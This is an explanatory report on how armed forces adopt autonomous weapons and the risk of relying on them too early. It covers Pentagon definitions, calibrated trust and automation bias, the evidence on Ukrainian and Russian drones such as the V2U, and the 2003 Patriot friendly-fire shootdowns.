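# Military adoption of autonomous weapons and the risk of trusting them too early

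## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean to trust one too early?

An autonomous weapon is one that can pick out a target and attack it without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had a few for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, lists the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot air defence system and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars. Interest has grown since. The US Defense Department (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a public radio report. These include software for surveillance and planning as well as weapons.

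A military can make two mistakes with an autonomous weapon. It can rely on the weapon before anyone has good evidence that it works in the intended setting, and then shoot down its own aircraft or kill civilians. Or it can leave a reliable weapon unused, or keep overruling it, and lose people the weapon would have saved. People who argue about either mistake tend to misunderstand each other from the start because they mean different things by "autonomous" and "trust".

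### Who picks the target

No international forum has an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The American definitions, set out in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), are used in public debate and are a reasonable place to start. Their wording may change, since the White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review the directive within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

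A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. For example, a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a fire-and-forget missile, which then guides itself to the target. The software in such a weapon may track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and provide terminal guidance (steering through the last part of the flight), but the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as a person decided what to hit.

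An *autonomous weapon system* selects its own targets. A clear example is the Harpy, a loitering munition, which is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in striking its target. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Harpy works. In its autonomous mode, it circles for up to nine hours until it detects a radar signal that matches its onboard library, then homes in on the source. People choose the area and the list of radars, but the weapon selects the particular radar it hits.

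A weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and stop an engagement. The Pentagon calls such weapons *operator-supervised*. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on air defence for more than 35 years, describes two modes of the Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Both modes use the same missiles and radar, and flipping a switch to automatic makes the battery an autonomous weapon.

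Most people outside the Pentagon talk about loops instead. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. These roughly match the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised classes, and the Congressional Research Service uses "out of the loop" for a weapon that needs no supervisor. The match is only rough because an operator can select a column of tanks in one decision, and a semi-autonomous weapon may then make several attacks based on it. Writers also use "autonomy" differently. Hawley reserves the word for systems that humans cannot intervene in while they operate, so he calls a weapon with a working stop button "near-autonomous", while the Pentagon calls it autonomous.

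Whether a weapon is autonomous doesn't depend on how sophisticated its software is. CSIS cites the Harpy, which is decades old, to show that ordinary software without machine learning can be enough for an autonomous weapon. Using AI to improve a new hypersonic missile's flight path would not make it autonomous, because the AI would steer the missile without selecting its target. Decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject, can heavily influence an attack but are not weapons themselves.

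### The formation that scatters

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous looks firm on paper. Just Security tests it with an imagined attack.

Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. Under the Pentagon's directive, a particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group", so an operator may select the whole formation and the drones still count as semi-autonomous. A general class of target does not qualify, and neither does a particular model of tank. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered and hidden, which makes the classification less clear.

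The drones could search the area for single tanks and attack the ones they find. But once the formation is gone, a camera can't show which tanks belonged to it. A drone's software can detect a tank of the right type in roughly the right place, but that tank may be one of the original vehicles or may have driven in from another unit ten minutes ago. If the drones attack whatever tanks they find, they are in practice selecting targets from a general class, as an autonomous weapon does, even though nobody has changed their hardware or software since launch.

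Limiting the search area helps, but according to Just Security, it is uncertain whether the search would still stay within the operator's original choice. The directive requires a weapon to break off, or get more input from its operator, when it cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. But it gives no figure for how tightly a target group must stay together or how long a selection remains valid. It is also unclear how far the commander who approved the first target package is responsible if the strike breaks the law of war.

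The commander in this story believed she was trusting the drones to fly to a target and hit it, but she ended up trusting them to decide what the target was. She would learn very little about how well they choose targets from evidence that they steer well.

### Belief, reliance and the organisation

When people say that soldiers trust a machine, they may mean the operator's *belief* or the operator's *reliance*. Belief, such as whether a sergeant thinks the system is accurate, can be measured with a questionnaire. Reliance shows in behaviour, such as whether the sergeant checks a track marked "hostile" against other information before letting the missile launch. A sergeant who seriously doubts the system may still follow its recommendation when there are only a few seconds to decide. An army as an institution can also rely on a weapon, through what it buys, how many people it assigns and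 what it trains them to do.

*Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. In a hypothetical example, a weapon's software identifies ships correctly 99 times in 100 on the open sea and 80 times in 100 in a crowded harbour. An operator who accepts the software's identifications at sea but checks a second source in the harbour has about the right level of trust. If he accepts them all in the harbour too, one in five will be wrong. But if he would be right only 70 times in 100 there without the software, relying on his own judgement instead would make things worse, and it may be better to hold fire until he knows more. Calibration therefore depends on the alternatives and the consequences of a mistake, as well as on the system's reliability.

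Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes *automation bias* as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system even when evidence contradicts it. She calls it the chief danger in teams of people and machines, and argues that putting a person in the loop can create a false sense of security, because that person may go along with the machine.

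The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is the more reliable source. It does not include refusing the advice of a machine that is less reliable than you, which is sensible. Kahn does not use the term, but she gives a good example of the harm it could do. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the US Navy tells the pilot to keep his hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than even an elite pilot can and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

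People are also an imperfect standard for judging machines. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which his snipers, his machine-gun team and the radio intercepts all indicated enemy movement. He authorised his men to fire, but they engaged the wrong location and wounded two American Rangers. Ramos opposes handing such decisions to machines, but concedes that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

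An organisation shows *institutional over-trust* when its purchases, rules, staffing or training rely on a system more than the evidence supports, whatever individual operators believe. The earlier terms don't quite cover this. For example, an army might buy an air defence system with an automatic mode and, because of that mode, cut each shift from three operators to one. The remaining operator may think the software is poor and say so openly. But the other two used to check tracks against the flight schedule and talk to headquarters, and when several tracks appear at once she can't do both their work and her own. The battery would then be relying almost completely on its software, even though a survey would show that its crew was sceptical.

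A similar split between expert doubt and official confidence occurred in the US Army after the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot had fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode, and the Army was pleased with it. Hawley writes that self-congratulation led to complacency and then to "unwarranted trust in, and reliance on" that mode. In 1992 he warned the people developing the system and its training. He also wrote a paper on the subject, but without success. His account calls for some care because he was on the losing side of an internal argument, but it is first-hand. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats an organisation's policies and procedures as a source of bias, and compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis in that respect.

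More recent signs suggest that people close to a project can know of risks their organisation has done little to prepare for. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. KJZZ reported that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach its guidelines for responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The officials surveyed build systems rather than operate them, and some of the projects were at an early stage. A competent team should find risks, so the worrying findings are the uncertainty about monitoring and the unfilled posts.

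### Evidence for which conditions?

A force trusts a weapon *too early* when it relies on the weapon more than the evidence supports for the conditions in which it will be used. The age of the technology matters little, because a missile system with 20 years of service can still be unproven in a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Patriot's automatic mode is a good example of how evidence that a weapon works in one setting may not apply in another. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little at that height resembles an incoming warhead, and commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered air where it is much easier to mistake one kind of object for another. Hawley's early studies for the Army supported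 the view that the logic could not handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably enough to be used there against ordinary aircraft.

Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but cannot replace human judgement in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. His second claim is harder to accept than his first, because it predicts what no machine will ever do and rests more on argument than on tests. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) raises the broader worry that AI's success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to its performance in war, which is rare and unpredictable and so offers few chances to learn from experience.

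The definition concerns evidence, so a force that relies on an untested weapon has trusted it too early even if the weapon works, because the force had no good grounds for knowing that it would. The definition doesn't require proof of perfection. The Pentagon's directive refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and expressly rejects minimizing risk by never firing. The acceptable level depends on what is at stake, including what happens to the people the weapon was supposed to protect if it stays switched off. Once the evidence is good enough for a given use, refusing to rely on the weapon for that use is also a mistake.

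### Buying, authorising, deferring

A force can rely on a weapon too early when it buys the weapon, when it authorises how much autonomy the weapon has, or when an operator defers to the weapon in a particular engagement. Different people make these decisions, often years apart.

Buying a system limits what everyone can do afterwards. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. ARI is an advocacy group that wants certification before contracts, so it has an interest in this argument, but *Machine Failing* (2024), an academic article on software and military accidents, supports part of it. The article argues that accidents are more likely when developers hear from military operators only at the final tests, too late to change the basic design. Crews then get confusing displays and have to find hidden faults in the field.

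Authorising autonomy means choosing a weapon's mode, through either a rule or a commander's order. The rule or order might allow a battery to run in automatic, or drones to search a particular valley until noon. An operator defers when a track appears on her console and she does not override the machine's answer. She can refuse to defer only if earlier decisions have left her enough time and information.

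Because these decisions are separate, a military can field a weapon early without relying on it early. Fielding, in the Pentagon's sense, means making a weapon available for operational use, and a force can do that while limiting the weapon's autonomy. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But an operator still decides whether to attack, according to Just Security, which cites a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. This makes attacks somewhat slower, and impossible when the radio link fails, but it lets the buyer see how well the software finds targets before allowing it to attack them without an operator's approval.

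When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, it similarly advised crews not to use automatic mode, but it left the mode in the system. Crews switched it on in 1991 because Scud missiles came in too fast for a person to work through each engagement.

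## Which autonomous weapons do armed forces use now?

Patriot is one of a small group of air defences that have had automatic modes for decades. Another is Aegis, which links a warship's radar to its missiles. ARI also includes Phalanx in this group, a radar-guided gun that is a ship's last defence against an incoming missile.

Few people dispute what these older weapons can do, but the newer ones are harder to judge. Most drones that news reports call autonomous still need a person to pick the target, and the evidence about the exceptions comes mainly from wreckage and from one side in a war.

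### Missiles, radars and simple rules

An air defence system in automatic mode tracks objects with radar, checks each track against a set of rules and fires at any object that fits them unless the crew halts it. According to ARI, Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then instructions, so engineers can work out afterwards why the system fired. Many newer drones recognise objects with software trained on examples, and engineers cannot reliably work out why such software acted as it did.

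Israel has had the radar-hunting Harpy since the early 1990s, according to Just Security, which calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Simple rules work for these weapons because their targets are easy to tell apart from most other things. Few other things fly at a ship as fast as an anti-ship missile or broadcast like an air-defence radar. Targets are harder to distinguish in crowded airspace, where crews of both Patriot and Aegis have mistakenly shot down aircraft. It is well documented that the automatic modes exist, but much harder for outsiders to tell how often crews use them.

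### Finishing an attack after the radio link fails

Ukraine's most common strike drones are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link is their weak point. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the link just as the drone begins its final approach. Hills and buildings can also cut the link, and a signal delay of two or three seconds makes a fast-moving vehicle very hard to hit.

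Terminal guidance gets round this by having a small computer on the drone fly the last stretch. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper based on dozens of interviews with military officials and manufacturers, describes a widely used system called the VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone to the area and looks for a target on the video feed. When she finds one, she activates the lock, and the software steers the drone towards the selected point without further input, so the drone can finish the attack even if it loses its radio link. If the link holds, the pilot can make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

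A drone module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target, a second flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. CSIS gives an average range of about 1 km for recognising targets in combat, well outside the reach of a portable jammer.

These drones are semi-autonomous, like a fire-and-forget missile, because the pilot selects the target. According to CSIS's June 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy*, a strike with one FPV drone still takes three to six people, typically including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

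Russia's mass-produced equivalent is the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that once the operator has locked on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background. It doesn't classify the object as a tank or anything else. If it lost a military truck behind trees and picked up an ambulance instead, it couldn't distinguish the two. Only the operator can tell soldiers from civilians, and must do so before locking on. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the better-known and much more expensive Lancet.

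Some long-range drones instead rely on a person for the final approach. Ukraine's Lyutyi reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It can fly parts of its route by itself, but operators mostly steer the final approach by hand, even when the target is more than 1,250 km away.

### The claimed hit rates

The commonly quoted figure is that terminal guidance raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. It comes from CSIS's interviews, in which people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were right. However, they were not reporting a controlled trial, and some of them sell the equipment.

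The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. If the claimed rate is right, a novice becomes several times more effective and an expert perhaps twice as effective. That is still a large gain for an army short of trained people, since soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in less than a day. But "success" is loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable" radius, which usually means hitting the tank somewhere, not necessarily destroying it.

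A fair test would send the same pilots, with and without the module, against the same kinds of target under the same jamming, and count every launch. Without such a test, the best evidence is what units reported as the technology spread.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it bought that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War, found that neither army was yet using such drones at scale in early June 2025. One manufacturer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, which is hard to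 reconcile with the 1 km average in CSIS's interviews. He also said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly further.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting spread through short-range FPV drones from 2025 and reached fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. The best known of these fixed-wing drones is the American-designed Hornet. It costs $6,000, has a range of more than 100 km and can carry 4.5 kg, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, cites analysts' assessment that intermediate-range drones struck Russian logistics vehicles 130 times in May 2026.

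The 130 strikes show that the drones were reaching convoys, but the hit rate is unknown because nobody has published the number of launches that missed. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms*, a September 2026 overview, notes that reliable numbers do not exist but that reports suggest drones with AI targeting and guidance are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. Such drones could still be "everywhere", since even 2% of two million drones is 40,000.

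A pilot in the Kharkiv region, whose call sign is Mex, said he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away without terminal guidance, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. There is now good evidence that terminal guidance helps, but not for the figure of 70 to 80%.

### The V2U

Russia's V2U is the best candidate for a new weapon that finds its own targets in combat. It is a loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kg, a camera and an American-designed Nvidia computer. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, said in a June 2025 analysis that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's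 Sumy region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was using up to 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

The drone also had a manual mode, in which an operator could fly it over the mobile-phone network using a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. Outsiders therefore could not easily tell whether a person or the drone had picked a given target.

The Russian V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, according to CSIS. Nobody could have steered these later drones or called them off after launch. That doesn't prove that they selected targets, since a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. But the V2U also reportedly runs an object-recognition network called YOLOv5, which would be odd to install on a drone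 that only flew to coordinates. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that level of confidence seems about right.

The most frequently cited V2U attack is weaker evidence that the drones choose their own targets than the wreckage is. In May 2025, seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, near a parcel depot and a market. According to Beskrestnov, the drones detected a cluster of vehicles and people, formed a circle and then dived. CSIS treats this as group decision-making by the drones. But the attack happened about five months before anyone found a V2U without a modem, so a person may have picked the targets or redirected the group.

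If the software did select them, Long War Journal suggests two possible explanations. The software may have been unable to distinguish civilian from military targets, or its programmers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says that a drone can recognise armour and howitzers fairly easily because they look distinctive, but would struggle to identify a military passenger in an ordinary car unless it saw soldiers in uniform get in.

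In its June 2026 paper, CSIS applies a higher standard of autonomy than the Pentagon does, so the paper may seem to contradict CSIS's earlier one. CSIS writes that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though the V2U has come closest. End-to-end autonomy here means that a person gives the machine a goal and the machine plans the route, finds the target and picks the method of attack. The Pentagon's definition requires only that the machine select and engage targets.

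The same problem arose in July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) appears to describe this attack and reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. McAuliffe calls it partial autonomy, in which people picked the general area and software selected the final strike point. The drone fully met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon if the software picked one vehicle or building out of everything in that area, but not if it only picked where to hit a target someone had already selected. The code can show what the drone was able to look for, but not what the operator had done before launch.

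Ukrainians have made similar claims about their own drones, with less evidence. *Without an Operator and Without Communications* (Shpodareva, 2026) reports that Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone developer, told New Scientist about a test some two years earlier in which drones found and struck people without an operator. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has claimed that a Ukrainian drone selected targets without a link to a pilot during strikes in Crimea, though it is not in mass production. Both men had an interest in being believed, since Kokhanovskyi builds drones and Fedorov ran the ministry that buys them.

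### Operation Spiderweb and the Kargu-2

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in what it called Operation Spiderweb. The attack used more than a hundred drones, according to *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025). Each quadcopter could keep flying after it lost its radio signal, identify and rank targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. But operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, so the drones were semi-autonomous.

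That definition is much easier to apply to Spiderweb than to the tank formation that scatters. Parked aircraft stay where they are, so the group an operator selects on a screen is still the same group when the drone arrives. It remains unclear how many of the drones lost their links and needed the software.

The dispute over the Kargu-2 is older and has less evidence behind it. Libyan government forces used this small strike drone, made by the Turkish company STM, in the country's second civil war. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described the potential use of autonomous weapons there. According to Just Security's summary, drones identified and engaged supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts took this to mean that the weapon was fully autonomous. STM disputed that and states that a human operator is meant to carry out the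 drone's precision strikes in full.

A drone with terminal guidance can also attack without a data connection after a person has selected its target, so the missing connection doesn't prove that the Kargu-2 acted as an autonomous weapon. Proving this would take evidence that no operator had selected the convoys beforehand, such as mission logs, recovered software or testimony from the crew. STM's statement doesn't resolve the question either, because a manufacturer can describe how it meant customers to use a drone but not how they used it.

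An autonomous weapon may have hunted down rebel fighters in Libya, but nobody has proved it, and later accounts have tended to leave out this uncertainty. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* (2024), for example, reports that UN experts suggested the world's "first truly autonomous killer robot" had hunted the fighters down.

### Aircraft, boats and ground robots

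Larger uncrewed weapons receive a lot of funding, but there is less public evidence of autonomous attacks by them than by small drones. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Prototypes first flew in 2025, and the aircraft are not known to have been used in combat.

Russia's experience is a reason for caution about such plans. The company Kronshtadt presented its Grom in 2021 as an uncrewed combat aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones. By 2024 the Grom was still in development, and CSIS found no evidence that anyone had fielded such a swarm. Kronshtadt's Orion has been used in combat, but CSIS judges it a conventionally piloted drone with limited automated assistance. Ukrainian specialists who took recovered Orions apart found none of the advanced onboard computing that AI usually requires.

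Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* counts success in the Black Sea among the innovations that helped Ukraine reverse recent Russian gains, but boats can be effective without being autonomous. A June 2026 CSIS paper described uncrewed boats and ground robots as depending on a continuous link to an operator, who navigates, identifies targets and fires. The United States has a project called Whiplash to build autonomous armed jet skis, which Just Security listed as under development in 2026.

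Claims about weapons that attack boats need the same care. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, said it had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and the company's other claims about the Lancet's upgrades suggested that software had guided the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one of these strikes thought the flight path looked more like that of a drone steered by a person.

Ground robots have fought in at least one sizeable attack. In December 2024, Ukraine sent dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones, without infantry, against Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Some of the vehicles cleared mines and others fired machine guns. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people controlled all of the machines remotely, so soldiers were out of danger but still chose the targets. South Korea has sentry guns along its border with the North. Computer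 Weekly calls them autonomous but doesn't explain who authorises them to fire, so its description isn't enough to classify them.

### Able to attack, not allowed to

An engineer can often work out what a weapon is able to do from its parts, but can't tell from wreckage what its owners permit it to do, because that depends on orders and training.

The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, has limited autonomy. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link. In practice, according to Just Security, operators piloted them for most of the flight and gave up control only at the final dive.

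The gap is wider for Anduril's Altius, whose operators reportedly approve each attack even though the drone could attack without them. Software connects several of these drones so they can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks. Anduril markets this software with an operator "on the loop", who could let an attack go ahead by doing nothing. The evidence that operators approve each attack is still the 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, who had a reason to sound reassuring, and practice may have changed since. A customer could loosen this rule without visibly changing the drone.

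Just Security interprets the Pentagon's directive to mean that the US military currently authorises no offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and it found no reports to the contrary. The Pentagon has not directly confirmed this.

Ukraine also leaves decisions to attack to people, according to CSIS, although it has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Some of its equipment is already close to being autonomous. The software in ZIR, a Ukrainian kit for drones, can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks, and lock on from 1 km away. Its maker is working towards missions, uploaded by an operator before launch, in which the drone would find and attack targets within a zone. The same drone could then be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on which mission the operator loaded.

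An army can order Altius crews to approve every attack, and can tighten or relax that order as it learns how well the software performs. Late-model V2Us have no modem, so no order could give anyone control over them after launch.

The last column of the table grades the evidence about who selects the target, and not how often the weapon hits it.

| System | What the machine does | What the person does | Evidence |
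|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode | Selects and fires at incoming objects | Switches the mode on; can stop an attack | Strong |
| Harpy | Finds and attacks radars on a list | Chooses the area and the list | Strong |
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Flies the final approach | Selects the target | Strong |
| Molniya | Follows a moving object to impact | Selects the target | Fairly strong |
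| V2U, late 2025 | Navigates and probably selects targets | Launches it | Moderate: wreckage and Ukrainian intelligence |
| Spiderweb drones | Fly on without a link; rank targets | Selects the target group | Moderate |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Disputed | Disputed | Weak |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Pursues a selected target | Pilots it until the final dive | Moderate |
| Altius | Can run a whole mission | Approves each attack | Limited: the maker's account |
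| Ukrainian ground robots at Lyptsi | Little without an operator | Steers and fires remotely | Fairly strong |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Flies as a prototype | Not yet shown in combat | None from combat |

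## What went wrong when crews relied on automated air defences?

Within two weeks of the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both times, Patriot's software had reported an incoming missile. Investigators also found many other problems, including the crews' training, the rules on what they could fire at and their limited access to information about the surrounding airspace.

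These are the best-documented cases of soldiers relying too much on an automated weapon. People often cite the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as an example of the opposite mistake, because the crew reached the wrong conclusion even though the ship's computers reportedly had the right data.

### One minute to decide

Early on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing him and his navigator instantly.

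According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, appeared on their display. It seemed to be coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

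The software classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a missing reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. A Tornado descending towards its airfield met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The inquiry board thought these criteria were much too broad, because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world and not just the threat from Iraq.

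The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that gave no warning in the cockpit. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any challenge during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the missile battery.

The battery had little outside contact. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew spoke to battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The board thought that with more information, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed.

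According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile themselves, so there was a human in the loop who could have held fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But waiting would have put their lives at risk if the symbol was right, and the Army had trained them to engage early and "to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

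The Tornado case seems better described as institutional over-trust than as automation bias. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that writers often use it as an example of automation bias, since the operators could have overridden the machine. But the crew had almost no evidence that the machine was wrong. The transponder's silence was consistent with the symbol, and the equipment that might have corrected both was in transit.

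The American and British inquiries agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but they emphasised different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of which, including the rules of engagement, concerned Patriot and how the Army operated it.

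### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, according to Hawley, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby as a safeguard. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second check before each engagement.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened next. A Patriot battery mistook one jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre ordered two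 missiles launched, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley gives a different account, in which the officer directing the battle said, "Bring your launchers to ready", and meant only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

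Hawley also writes that the track on the screen was false and did not come from White's jet. Investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of the flight. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker locked on to White's F/A-18, which happened to be there.

Central Command's summary was the official account, but it did not explain what had fooled the operators. Although Hawley was writing 14 years later, he had studied the accidents for the Army and talked to the officer who led its inquiry, so his account deserves weight. It also explains why the standby order failed to help. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details.

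The second battery's report probably deserved less weight than it got. Suppose a radar shows a false missile once in every 1,000 tracks. If two radars make their errors independently, both will be wrong together about once in a million. But if the same interference causes both errors, they will be wrong together about once in 1,000, and the second report adds almost nothing. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, MIT professor Postol suggested that two Patriot radars tracking one aircraft in the same operating mode could produce a "ghost" missile, though he was open about this being a guess. Hawley's mention of interference is consistent with his explanation but doesn't confirm it.

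Operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort it. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation may not have been followed.

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the decision took Patriot out of the fight and did no harm only because there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept. If Iraq had fired another, soldiers on the ground could have died because of a rule meant to protect pilots.

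### What the Army had taught its crews

The RAF board, Hawley and the Defense Science Board (2005) each concluded that the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and a poor match for conditions in Iraq.

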